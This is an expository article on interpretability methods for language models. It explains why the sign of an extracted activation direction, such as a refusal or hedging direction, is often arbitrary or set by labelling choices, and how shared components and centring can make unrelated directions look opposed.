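# The sign of extracted directions in language models and the misreading of negative projections

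## What an extracted direction is and what its sign is taken to mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The network has a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. Researchers in interpretability, who study the insides of such networks, can often summarise a behaviour of the model, such as refusing a request or hedging an answer, as a direction, which is a single arrow in the space of those numbers. They can then score two behaviours by the angle between their directions, and the score is negative when the angle is wider than a right angle.

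A negative score sometimes means that the two behaviours are opposites. But the minus sign can also come from an arbitrary choice in the software, from how someone labelled the examples, or from a property that has little to do with either behaviour, such as the length of the reply.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than today's language models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) traces it to 2013 work on arithmetic with word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) note in *MAxBench* that one direction is often enough to steer a yes-or-no concept such as refusal, but a category such as animals or countries may need a more complex shape. Refusal and hedging are close enough to yes-or-no concepts that a single direction is a reasonable starting point.

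### Activations, projections and cosines

An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. Each of its activations has 2,560 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. The analyst has to choose which tokens to use. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes two common choices: the activation of the last token, which can draw on everything before it, and the average activation over all the tokens of the response.

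A direction is a vector taken to stand for a concept or behaviour. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, that a model's activations average (6, 5) on requests it should decline and (2, 2) on requests it should answer. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (4, 3), which points from the requests it should answer toward those it should decline. Only where the vector points matters, so analysts commonly divide it by its length, here 5, to get the unit vector (0.8, 0.6).

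The projection of an activation is how far it lies along a direction, computed by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the activation (3, 1) projects to 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0, and (1, −3) projects to 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0. Both activations fall on the answerable side despite their opposite signs, because the average answerable request projects to 2.8 and the average request that should be declined projects to 7.8, which puts the midpoint between the groups at 5.3. The sign would show which side an activation is on only if the scale were shifted to put zero at the midpoint. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) does this by rescaling the line so that the mean of the positive examples sits at 1 and the mean of the negative examples at −1.

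A cosine compares two directions with each other. Let hedged answers average (1, 6) and confident answers (8, 2), which makes the hedging direction (−7, 4). Then

$$\cos(r,h)=\frac{r\cdot h}{\|r\|\,\|h\|}=\frac{4\times(-7)+3\times 4}{5\times 8.06}\approx-0.40.$$

The cosine is 1 for arrows with identical headings, falls to 0 when they are perpendicular, and reaches −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. At −0.40 the angle is about 113 degrees, which is much closer to a right angle than to a reversal. Two directions with a negative cosine are called anti-aligned, a term that describes the angle but not its cause. If the analyst had subtracted hedged answers from confident ones, the same data would have given an arrow of (7, −4) and a cosine of +0.40.

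In a real model, a cosine of −0.40 would still need an explanation, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared their extracted directions with a random one in two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and every cosine had an absolute value below 0.045.

### Four ways of getting a direction

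Most methods start from contrast pairs, each made of two inputs or responses meant to differ only in the behaviour under study. Itai and colleagues pair a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan, keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

The worked example uses difference in means, which subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. The resulting direction always points towards whatever the analyst labelled positive. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that it also includes every property that systematically differs between the two sets, wanted or not. They looked for a direction for correct code, and in one of their pairs the correct and incorrect programs also differed in variable names and in whether they used a loop.

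Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which a cloud of points varies most. Programs often compute it using singular value decomposition (SVD), a closely related way of factoring a table of numbers. The vgel.me blog post *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* describes a method from a 2023 paper by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere. The method runs the model on pairs of prompts, one telling it to act extremely happy and the other extremely sad, and records the last-token activations. It then subtracts within each pair and takes the top principal component of the differences. This component defines an axis but doesn't determine which end is positive. The documentation of *EasySteer* (2025), a steering tool, states that a vector and its negative are equally valid results, so the tool projects the labelled examples onto the vector afterwards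 and flips it if the positive ones score lower on average. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a randomly chosen +1 or −1 before running PCA, which removes any consistent order within the pairs.

A linear probe is a small classifier. *AxBench* (2025) describes training one by multiplying each activation by a vector of weights, converting the result into a probability, and adjusting the weights until the probabilities match the labels. The finished weights are the direction, and they point towards the class with the label 1. Because training rewards separating the classes, a probe may settle on a different direction from the difference in means, one that detects the concept more accurately. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference in means estimates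 how activations move when the concept changes, provided that the change follows a fixed direction and the examples hold other factors steady.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rebuilds activations as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The weights usually cannot fall below zero, so the autoencoder can add a vector or leave it out, but cannot subtract it. Appapogu and colleagues take existing autoencoders, use labels to score each vector by how closely its weight tracks the presence of the concept, and keep the best.

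Every extraction method gives an estimate that depends on the examples. Braun and colleagues computed vectors for several behaviours from the same samples, varying only the prompt format. The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

### What people take the sign to mean

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes. If x is an activation, r the direction and c a number the experimenter chooses, the model continues from x + c·r. On the usual reading, given by vgel.me, a positive c makes the model act like the positive examples and a negative c makes it act like the negative ones. This is only a tendency, and in Braun and colleagues' tests on 36 sets of questions, steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of the samples.

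The convention explains much of why people read a minus sign as "the opposite". The negative end of a happy–sad direction means sadness because someone wrote sad prompts for that end. *From Stories to Features* does this for 1,036 concepts, pairing the stories for each concept with stories for an antagonist. Each such direction has opposition built into it. People also read a negative cosine between two separately extracted directions as opposition, though nothing in the extraction guarantees it.

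The sign of the cosine between two emotion directions is not a reliable guide to whether the words are opposites. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), the directions for "optimistic" and "upset" have a cosine of −0.83, as their meanings would suggest. But Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found no model in which opposites such as happy and sad had a negative cosine. The lowest value for that pair was +0.322. Jeong suspects that this may hide a real contrast, since activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, which raises all the cosines. A negative cosine can also be mistaken for evidence that two directions are opposite. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, describes the directions for curious and urgent prompts as geometrically opposite because their cosine is −0.252, but that is an angle of only about 105 degrees, and both directions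 were measured from the same set of "calm" prompts.

### Refusal as "anti-hedging"

The refusal direction, as Itai and colleagues define it for a given layer, is the mean activation at the final token of harmful queries minus the mean at the final token of harmless ones:

$$r=\bar{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The refusal direction comes from contrasting requests the model is expected to decline with harmless requests it is expected to answer, when it has read them but not yet answered. It is called "refusal" because of that expectation and because adding the vector in steering experiments causes refusals. The negative end therefore represents ordinary harmless requests, which are not especially hedged or confident. There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and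 found that different categories gave distinct ones.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst has a refusal direction and a hedging direction, the second extracted by contrasting answers full of "perhaps" and "it depends" with confident answers. The cosine between them is −0.4, so the analyst concludes that refusing is the opposite of hedging and starts to describe refusal as "anti-hedging". The conclusion has some basis, since a flat "I can't help with that" leaves no room for "perhaps". But refusing and hedging both look like forms of caution, so one might have expected a positive cosine.

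Zhong and Li provide a real example of the same ambiguity. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona and measured its cosine with the refusal direction at layer 20, getting −0.180 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.279 in Qwen2.5-7B. They call the two directions approximately orthogonal in the main text, but in an appendix they interpret the same numbers as showing that the persona vector has a component that "actively opposes refusal". The minus sign may have a simpler explanation. The instructions used as the negative pole of compliance told the model to refuse, deflect, and bury its answers under caveats and hedges, so subtracting their activations would tend to produce a direction that points away from refusal. Refusing and hedging are at the same end of this direction because the labels put them there.

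This reading matters in practice because people use projections to monitor models. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) takes activations from messages in which users disclose suicidal thoughts, projects them onto a refusal direction built from other material, and measures how well the score separates refusals from engaged replies. Someone could monitor a hedging direction in the same way. If its cosine with the refusal direction is −0.4, an activation that moves ten units along the refusal direction and in no other direction drops four units on the hedging scale, whatever the model goes on to write. How the operator should interpret that drop depends on what produced the −0.4. It has four possible causes, and more than one can contribute.

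1. The sign was arbitrary. The method returned an axis with no preferred end, as PCA does, and the software happened to hand back the end that made the cosine negative. The operator could not tell whether a falling score meant less hedging or more without first testing the direction on answers that people had marked as hedged.

2. The sign followed a labelling convention. Somebody decided which examples were positive and what to set against them, and another reasonable decision would have given a plus. A low score would then tell the operator that an activation resembles the negative examples, which is useful only to someone who knows what those were.

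3. The two directions share a component that belongs to neither behaviour. If refusals are short and hedged answers long, and the activations register length, then one direction leans towards "short" and the other towards "long", and they point apart for that reason alone. The hedging score would drop at any curt reply, including a curt and correct answer to a harmless question.

4. The behaviours really are opposed, so that whatever moves the model towards refusing moves it away from hedging. The operator could then treat a falling hedging score as fair evidence of a coming refusal, and expect it to hold up when the length and wording of the replies changed.

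## What the mathematics fixes about the sign

An arbitrary sign is the easiest explanation of a negative cosine to check, because whether the sign is arbitrary depends only on the extraction method. Some methods maximise a quantity that is the same for a vector v and its negative, −v, so the sign they return is arbitrary. Other methods fix the sign using labels or a constraint that rules out negative weights.

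### Why PCA and SVD leave the sign open

PCA looks for the unit vector v along which the activations vary most. If x₁, …, xₙ are the activations after centring (subtracting their average), the variance along v is the average of their squared projections. Squaring removes the sign:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big((-v)\cdot x_i\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_i\big(v\cdot x_i\big)^2.$$

So if v reaches the maximum, −v does too. Each later component solves the same problem but must also be perpendicular to the earlier ones, and if v meets that condition, so does −v.

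SVD starts from a table X with one row per activation and one column per coordinate, and writes it as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. The right singular vector v is an axis in activation space. The left singular vector u lists how far each row lies along that axis, up to a scale, and σ is a non-negative number for the strength of the term. Flipping both vectors changes nothing, because the two minus signs cancel:

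$$\sigma\,(-u)(-v)^{\top}=\sigma\,u\,v^{\top}.$$

The signs of u and v can only flip together, because flipping one alone would require a negative σ, which the definition excludes. Bro, Leardi and Johnsen (2013), in *Solving the sign indeterminacy for multiway models*, consider this ambiguity only moderately important within a single analysis of a two-way table. If the axis flips, the scores flip with it, so the relationship between samples and variables stays the same. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone keeps v, discards u, and compares v with an axis from another run.

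In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) ran two standard MATLAB SVD routines on the same small table of positive numbers, and the routines returned opposite signs for three of the four pairs of singular vectors. They also computed the main axes of variation in repeated random draws of 200 from a set of 265 photographs of ten people's faces. When they displayed the axes as pictures, the second axis, and occasionally the third, changed into its photographic negative between draws. The picture and its negative are opposite vectors, but they describe the same variation among the faces.

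If two components have equal variance, the ambiguity is worse than a sign. Suppose the activations have variance λ along both v₁ and v₂, two perpendicular principal components. Then the variance along any unit vector between them is

$$\lambda\cos^2\theta+\lambda\sin^2\theta=\lambda,$$

and PCA may return any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, compare the two situations to an ellipse and a circle. An ellipse has a long axis that anyone can find, though it has no preferred end, while a circle has no axis to find. They add that measured variances are never exactly equal, so a program may well return the same axes each time it sees the same data. With new samples and nearly equal variances, however, the axes can turn a long way. Two runs could even return perpendicular vectors from the same plane, with a cosine of 0, and the right comparison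 would then be between the planes.

### Three runs and a misleading average

Let s and t each be +1 or −1, according to which end of an axis the software returned. For two directions a and b,

$$\cos(sa,\,tb)=s\,t\,\cos(a,b).$$

If the sign of either direction is arbitrary, so is the sign of the cosine between them, and only its absolute value is informative. For example, suppose an analyst takes the refusal direction from a difference in means and the hedging direction from PCA, without checking which end of the PCA direction corresponds to more hedging. Cosines of −0.4 and +0.4 are then the same result.

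*Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) applies the same reasoning to directions in a 300-dimensional word embedding space. Because each fit has its own sign, the paper takes the absolute cosine between directions. It warns against relying on the size of the cosine, since two directions at a modest angle can have completely different nearest words. It therefore also compares the top 20 words for each direction.

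Averaging signed cosines can hide strong agreement. Suppose an analyst runs PCA three times on different samples, and every pair of runs agrees on the axis with an absolute cosine of 0.9. The third run happens to come back flipped. The cosine between the first two runs is 0.9, and each of their cosines with the third is −0.9, so the average is

$$\frac{0.9-0.9-0.9}{3}=-0.3.$$

An analyst who saw only the average cosine would report that the runs mildly disagree, at an angle of about 107 degrees, when they found nearly the same axis. If each run's sign were independently positive or negative with equal probability, all three would match only a quarter of the time, and the average would be −0.3 the other three quarters. Averaging the vectors themselves is just as risky. The mean of the three unit vectors has length 0.37 when one of them is flipped, compared with 0.97 when they all point nearly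 the same way.

### The triangle test

With three directions, one quantity survives every flip. Multiply the three pairwise cosines:

$$P=\cos(a,b)\,\cos(b,c)\,\cos(c,a).$$

Each direction appears in exactly two of the factors. Replacing a with −a changes the sign of the first and third cosines but not the second, so P stays the same. The same goes for b and c, and therefore for any combination of flips. In the three-run example, P is 0.9 × (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.729, the same as without the flip.

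If three directions have positive pairwise cosines when properly oriented, assigning their signs arbitrarily will either leave all three cosines positive or make two of them negative. It can't make all three negative, because flipping a direction changes the sign of two cosines, which keeps the product of the three positive.

When signs are arbitrary, a single negative cosine is no evidence that two directions are opposed, because flipping one of them makes the cosine positive. Suppose the analyst adds a direction for abstention to the refusal and hedging example. Abstention here means that the model declines to answer because it doesn't know. In invented numbers, abstention has a cosine of 0.5 with refusal and 0.3 with hedging, while refusal and hedging still have a cosine of −0.4 with each other. The product of the three cosines is −0.06, so no choice of signs makes all three positive.

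If all three signs are arbitrary, though, the test cannot determine which pair should have the negative cosine. Flipping the hedging direction changes its cosine with refusal to +0.4 and its cosine with abstention to −0.3, so the analyst could now call abstention "anti-hedging" instead. A negative product also doesn't show that the behaviours are opposed, since centring a set of directions can produce one too.

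Three behaviours cannot all be opposites of one another, because the three cosines between their directions must average at least −0.5. For unit vectors a, b and c, the squared length of a + b + c equals 3 plus twice the sum of the cosines. This cannot be negative, so the sum is at least −1.5. The same limit means that three runs that agree with absolute cosines of 0.9 will always pass the triangle test, whatever their signs.

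For a larger set, the analyst can pick one direction as a reference, flip every other direction whose cosine with it is negative, and recheck the table. If no negative cosines are left, arbitrary signs alone can explain all the original ones. Any that remain belong to triangles with a negative product, and no further flipping will remove them all.

A small change in the examples can reverse the sign of a cosine near zero. A triangle may pass or fail by chance if the cosine on one of its sides is no larger in magnitude than those Zhong and Li measured with a random direction.

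### Signs that come from labels

The difference in means always points towards the class that the analyst called positive, so its sign is not ambiguous in this way. Exchanging the two classes turns r into −r.

Swapping the two labels also reverses the sign of a linear probe's direction. Logistic regression, a common kind of probe, turns the score w·x + b into a probability using a function σ that satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). So if w and b fit the original labels best, −w and −b fit the swapped labels equally well.

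Training on labels does not always fix the sign, however. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) labels prompts 1 if they contain a concept and 0 if they don't, and extracts directions in several ways. One method trains a more flexible classifier and takes the main eigenvector of a matrix built from the classifier's gradients, which describe how its output changes with each coordinate of the activation. Each gradient g enters the matrix as ggᵀ, which is the same for g and −g, so the matrix loses the information about which class is which, even though the classifier learned it. The paper sets the sign by orienting every direction, whatever the method, so that projections correlate positively with the labels.

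When labels fix both directions, the sign of their cosine is no longer arbitrary, but it still depends on which class was called positive for each direction. Swapping the classes for one direction flips that direction, so the triangle test still applies, and no renaming of classes can turn three negative cosines into three positive ones.

Changing the baseline is a different operation, because it produces a new direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the refusal direction (4, 3) had a cosine of −0.40 with a hedging direction that contrasted hedged answers with confident ones. If the analyst had contrasted the hedged answers, at (1, 6), with the average answerable request, at (2, 2), the hedging direction would have been (−1, 4) and the cosine

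$$\frac{4\times(-1)+3\times4}{5\times4.12}\approx+0.39.$$

"Hedged" is the positive class both times. The sign changed because hedged answers are compared first with confident answers and then with ordinary requests.

### Independent components and sparse dictionaries

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering separate sources from mixtures of them. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses the standard example of a room with two people talking and two microphones, each of which records a blend of both voices. ICA models the recordings as a sum of terms sa, where s is a source and a is its vector of mixing weights. Since (−s)(−a) = sa, ICA cannot determine the sign of either from the recordings.

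The ICA search procedure doesn't fix the sign. It looks for projections whose distribution is as far as possible from a bell curve, often using kurtosis as the measure. Multiplying a source by α multiplies its kurtosis by α⁴, so α = −1 leaves it unchanged. With n sources, the search therefore has 2n optima, one for each source and one for its negative. In Hyvärinen and Oja's demonstration, the recovered voices had their signs reversed, and they call the ambiguity insignificant in most applications. It matters little for sound recordings, but it does matter when an analyst takes cosines between components from separate runs, because the sign of each cosine is arbitrary, as with PCA.

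ICA helps with rotation because, unlike PCA, it can separate sources of equal variance, as long as no more than one source is Gaussian. According to Kanavati and colleagues, only the sign, scale and order of the sources then remain unknown.

Sparse coding, like a sparse autoencoder, builds each activation from a few dictionary vectors. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical form, in which weights may be negative and the method penalises their absolute size. This again leaves the sign of a dictionary vector d undetermined, because d with weight 3 and −d with weight −3 make the same contribution to an activation and incur the same penalty.

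Ordinary sparse autoencoders prevent this sign flip by not allowing negative weights. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive three common designs (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK) from the classical problem and show that each has this restriction. If d has weight 3, −d cannot replace it because it would need weight −3, so the sign is fixed without any labels.

The drawback is that −d is no longer a feature of the dictionary. An activation that points away from d normally gets a weight of zero, the same as one unrelated to d. If a concept has two opposite ends, the autoencoder needs a second vector pointing roughly the other way. Suppose an autoencoder has one vector that is active on refusals and another on hedged text, with a cosine of −0.4 between them. The minus sign is fixed, and it means that adding the refusal vector lowers the projection onto the hedging vector. It doesn't mean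 that refusal is the negative end of a hedging scale, because the hedging vector has no negative end.

Zhu and colleagues restore two-ended axes by keeping the weights with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. In one example, a feature has a positive weight on the word "man" and a negative weight on "woman". Training doesn't determine which word gets the positive weight, so a different run could reverse the signs. The two ends also don't necessarily have opposite meanings. In an audit by Wieciech and colleagues, judges agreed on a nameable opposition in only 2 of 135 signed features.

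Fixing the sign doesn't make a dictionary unique. Non-negative matrix factorisation requires the dictionary vectors to be non-negative as well as the weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder requires this only of the weights. No two of the factorisation's dictionary vectors can have a negative cosine, because a sum of products of non-negative numbers cannot be negative. Yet *A particle-based variational approach to Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2018) points out that substantially different factorisations may reproduce the same data equally well.

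| Method | Would −v do equally well? | What sets the sign |
|---|---|---|
| PCA and SVD | Yes | Nothing, until someone orients the result |
| ICA | Yes | Nothing, until someone orients the result |
| Sparse coding with signed weights | Yes | Nothing, until someone orients the result |
| Main eigenvector of a classifier's gradient matrix | Yes | Nothing, until someone orients the result |
| Difference in means | No | Which class the analyst calls positive |
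| Linear probe | No | Which class has the label 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder with non-negative weights | No | The ban on negative weights |

### Orienting a component by its data

When a method leaves the sign open, an analyst can still choose it by a rule. Bro, Acar and Kolda proposed a rule that needs no labels. They argue that mathematics cannot determine the sign, but that a vector meant to represent some data should point the same way as most of those data.

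Their motivating example is a table of ten countries with figures for liquor, wine and beer consumption, life expectancy and heart disease. Every number is positive, yet MATLAB's first right singular vector was negative in all five entries, so it pointed directly away from the countries it summarised. Their rule would flip it. For a vector v and data vectors xᵢ, they compute

$$S(v)=\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(v\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)^2$$

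and reverse v if the total is negative. Squaring gives large projections more say, so this is a weighted majority. If one data vector projects to 5 and three others project to −1, the total is 25 − 3 = 22, and v keeps its sign although most of the data lie on the other side.

An SVD has two vectors to orient, and they must flip together. The rule scores the right vector against the rows of the table and the left vector against the columns. If the two scores call for different signs, the one with the larger absolute value wins. (Anyone programming this from the 2008 journal version should look up Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008), in *Erratum*, which corrects the last step of the printed algorithm, where this conflict comes up.)

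The rule works well for making runs comparable. Bro and colleagues resampled 61 fluorescence spectra 100 times and computed the first three components each time. The components kept switching sign between resamples until the correction made their signs consistent, so they could be compared directly. If the three samples were similar and lay mostly on one side of the axis, the rule would turn the −0.9s in the three-run example back into 0.9s.

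The method is much less useful for telling which end of an axis means refusal. The paper acknowledges that the sign becomes arbitrary when the projections are close to zero or the data point equally in all directions, and Bro, Leardi and Johnsen give centred data as an example. PCA normally centres its data, so it can run into this problem.

The rule can flip a component's sign when the mix of examples changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that refused and answered requests lie 10 units apart along a component, ignoring variation within each group. With 20 refused and 80 answered requests, centring puts the refused ones at +8 and the answered ones at −2. The score over the rows is 20 × 64 − 80 × 4 = 960, so the component points towards refusal. With 80 refused and 20 answered requests, the refused ones are at +2 and the answered ones at −8. The score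 is −960, so the rule flips the component to point towards answering. With 50 of each, the score is zero.

One PCA variant in *EasySteer* subtracts the midpoint of each contrast pair from both members, which leaves two vectors that are exact negatives of each other. Their contributions to the score cancel for every v, so the score over the rows is exactly zero.

The score over the columns then determines the sign by default. For an SVD, this score equals σ² times the difference between the sum of the squared positive entries of v and the sum of the squared negative ones. This is sensible for the drinks table, because a positive entry means more wine or more heart disease. An activation's coordinates have no such natural direction, so the rule would return a reproducible sign that doesn't indicate which end corresponds to refusal. Determining that still requires labelled examples.

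## How shared components and centring make unrelated directions look opposed

Once labelled examples have fixed the signs of two directions, a cosine of −0.4 between them can't be due to an arbitrary choice of sign. But the behaviours may still be unrelated. The cosine may be negative because both sets of examples also vary in another property, such as length, or because of subtractions the analyst made.

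### A shared component with opposite signs

Let u be a vector of length 1 that stands for a property belonging to neither behaviour. Split the refusal direction r and the hedging direction h into a part of their own and a multiple of u:

$$r=p+\alpha u,\qquad h=q+\beta u.$$

Suppose that p, q and u all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so that r and h have nothing in common except u. When r·h is multiplied out, every product vanishes except αβ. The squared lengths are 1 + α² and 1 + β², so

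$$\cos(r,h)=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2)(1+\beta^2)}}.$$

With α = −0.8 and β = 0.8, the cosine is −0.64/1.64, or about −0.39. Subtracting each direction's component along u leaves p and q, whose cosine is 0.

Reply length could produce these multiples. In an invented example, refusals average 40 words, ordinary and confident answers 200, and hedged answers 360. The analyst averages activations over each reply, and every extra 200 words moves that average one unit along u. Refusals are 160 words shorter than the ordinary answers they are contrasted with, which adds −0.8u to the refusal direction. Hedged answers are 160 words longer than confident ones, which adds +0.8u to the hedging direction. These length differences alone produce almost exactly the −0.4 that the analyst read as "anti-hedging".

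Averaging activations over tokens does not remove the effect of length. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports that in *CodeLlama-7B*, a code model, the ratio of two programs' lengths explained 72% of the variation in the cosine between their averaged activations. Itai and colleagues' refusal direction is less susceptible to length effects because it comes from the end of the request, before any reply exists. Reply length could affect it only if the model already represents how long its answer will be.

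The formula can also be used to calculate how large a shared component must be to produce a given cosine. The fraction of r's squared norm that lies along u is α²/(1 + α²), and the size of the cosine is the geometric mean of the two directions' fractions. For a cosine of −0.4, u must therefore account for about 40% of the squared norm of both directions, or 20% of one and 80% of the other. These are large shares, and an analyst who suspects that length is the shared component can measure whether it accounts for that much.

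If p and q have a nonzero cosine ρ, the numerator becomes ρ + αβ. A shared component can then hide a real opposition. Suppose the analyst compares refusals with another kind of short reply, so that α and β are both −0.8, and the behaviours' own parts, p and q, have a cosine of −0.5. The measured cosine is then (−0.5 + 0.64)/1.64, or about +0.09.

*A balloon effect* (2026) describes what looks like an extreme case. It measures how a model's internal state shifts when the model takes on a trait. The shifts for loving a target, merely thinking about it, and hating it had cosines between +0.81 and +0.89 with one another, which the paper attributes to a generic effect of attending to the target. Between 77% and 95% of the reproducible shift was common to all the traits tested. If 90% of two directions' squared length is common and the remaining 10% is exactly opposed, their cosine is 0.9 − 0.1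 = +0.8, so love and hate could be opposites in everything specific to them and still have a high cosine.

### Two contrasts with one baseline

An analyst can also create a shared component by using the same examples twice. Let a, b and c be the mean activations of three groups, and suppose for now that they are perpendicular and have length 1. Contrast both a and c with b:

$$(a-b)\cdot(c-b)=a\cdot c-a\cdot b-b\cdot c+b\cdot b=1.$$

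Each contrast has length √2, so the cosine between them is 1/2. The three groups are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the analyst has measured the 60-degree angle at corner b. Reversing one contrast changes the cosine to −1/2.

An analyst can introduce this reversal without noticing. Suppose the analyst gets the refusal direction by subtracting hedged answers from refusals, because hedged answers at least comply, and gets the hedging direction by subtracting confident answers from hedged ones. Hedged answers are then the negative end of the first contrast and the positive end of the second. If the three groups are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between the two directions is −1/2, and the refusal direction looks "anti-hedging" only because of how the contrasts were chosen.

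The mean activations of real groups are far from perpendicular, because all activations have a large part in common. That part cancels in each subtraction, but subtracting the same baseline from two groups still tends to make the differences point in similar directions. For example, if a, b and c are the mean activations of three random batches of the same kind of text, a − b and c − b contain only sampling error, yet their cosine tends to be around +1/2 because both contain the error in b. Drawing a separate baseline batch for each contrast makes the expected cosine zero. Separate batches don't help if the baseline examples have some property that the other two groups lack, because a fresh batch will have it too.

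Usman's curious and urgent directions both use the calm prompts as their baseline. Sharing a baseline pushes a cosine upwards, so it can't explain why the cosine between these directions is negative. The cosine is negative exactly when the calm prompts lie inside the sphere whose diameter is the line from the curious prompts to the urgent ones, so the calm prompts lay somewhere between the two.

Directions can also share a component that comes from the people who supplied the data. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, extracted directions for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech from Moshi, a model that listens and talks at the same time. Each direction was a difference in means from the same neutral baseline, and the same ten speakers supplied all the recordings. When Kuli built the two directions in each comparison from different speakers, the similarity between emotions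 fell by roughly a third.

### Subtracting the mean from a set of directions

Analysts who compare many directions at once sometimes subtract the average direction first, to take out whatever they all have in common. Take n perpendicular vectors of length 1, with mean m. The mean has squared length 1/n, and its dot product with each vector is also 1/n. After the subtraction,

$$(v_i-m)\cdot(v_j-m)=0-\frac1n-\frac1n+\frac1n=-\frac1n,\qquad \|v_i-m\|^2=1-\frac1n,$$

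and dividing the first by the second gives every pair a cosine of

$$-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

After centring, five unrelated directions all have a cosine of −0.25 with one another. Three have a cosine of −0.5, which fails the triangle test although no two of them are opposed. Any two directions have a cosine of exactly −1 after centring, even if it was 0.9 before, because the mean lies halfway between them and the centred vectors point away from it in opposite directions.

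For vectors in any arrangement, the general result follows from the fact that centred vectors sum to zero. Writing ṽ for a centred vector and expanding the squared length of the sum gives

$$0=\Big\|\sum_i\tilde v_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i\|\tilde v_i\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde v_i\cdot\tilde v_j.$$

Centred vectors sum to zero, so the dot products between different vectors must add up to a negative number unless all the original vectors were identical. Each centred vector's dot products with the others add up to minus its own squared length, so every nonzero centred vector has a negative cosine with at least one other.

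In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) proves this identity and notes that centred vectors of equal length always have an average cosine of exactly −1/(n − 1). An earlier version of the work treated averages near that value as evidence that language models spread categories of words as far apart as possible. Abrahao withdrew the claim because any centred set of vectors with roughly equal lengths would have given the same figure.

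The identity constrains the average but only weakly constrains any particular pair. With four directions, the forced average is −0.33, so a pair at −0.4 needs little further explanation. With 100 directions, the forced average is about −0.01, and a pair at −0.4 would stand out. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, centre between 377 and 463 vectors for characters a model can play, so the forced average is close to zero.

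*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that centring activations leaves a difference in means unchanged, because the same constant is subtracted from every activation and cancels. Unrelated directions can look opposed when the analyst instead centres the finished directions, or represents each behaviour by its mean activation and centres those means.

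Leaving the mean in can also mislead. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, into clusters. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after, so a common offset had made them look alike. The paper takes the second figure as consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions. But by Abrahao's identity, the average cosine of a large centred set of vectors with similar lengths will be close to zero in almost any arrangement.

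A better-looking result after centring is weak evidence that centring was right. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) checked 169 vectors for demographic groups against survey data. Subtracting the shared mean raised the pooled correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but the correlation fell within each of the three types of group where the authors tried it. They needed the within-type comparisons, so they left the vectors uncentred.

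### The precedent in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had this argument years earlier about functional MRI. The scanner records a signal over time from each voxel, a small block of the brain. To find out which regions work together, researchers choose a seed region and correlate its signal with every other voxel's. Signals across the whole brain tend to rise and fall together, partly because of breathing and heartbeat. Many laboratories therefore used regression to remove the global signal, the average over all voxels, from each voxel's signal. An influential 2005 study that did this reported that the resting brain is organised into two opposed networks.

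In 2009, Murphy, Birn and colleagues showed in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations* that the regression creates negative correlations by itself. After it, the voxels' signals add up to zero at every moment. The seed voxel's dot products with all the other voxels therefore add up to minus its own squared length, just as a centred direction's dot products with the other directions do. In 1,000 simulations with only two signals, the correlation between them after the regression was −1 every time.

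Murphy and colleagues then scanned 12 people at rest. Before the regression, at most 0.59% of any person's voxels had a clearly negative correlation with the seed. Afterwards, the average was about 5%. In the regions of the supposedly opposed network, correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.49 across people before the regression and averaged −0.42 afterwards. The −0.42 average is partly circular, because the researchers had picked those regions for their negative correlations after the regression. The earlier correlations are more informative, since they were positive in most of the 12 people.

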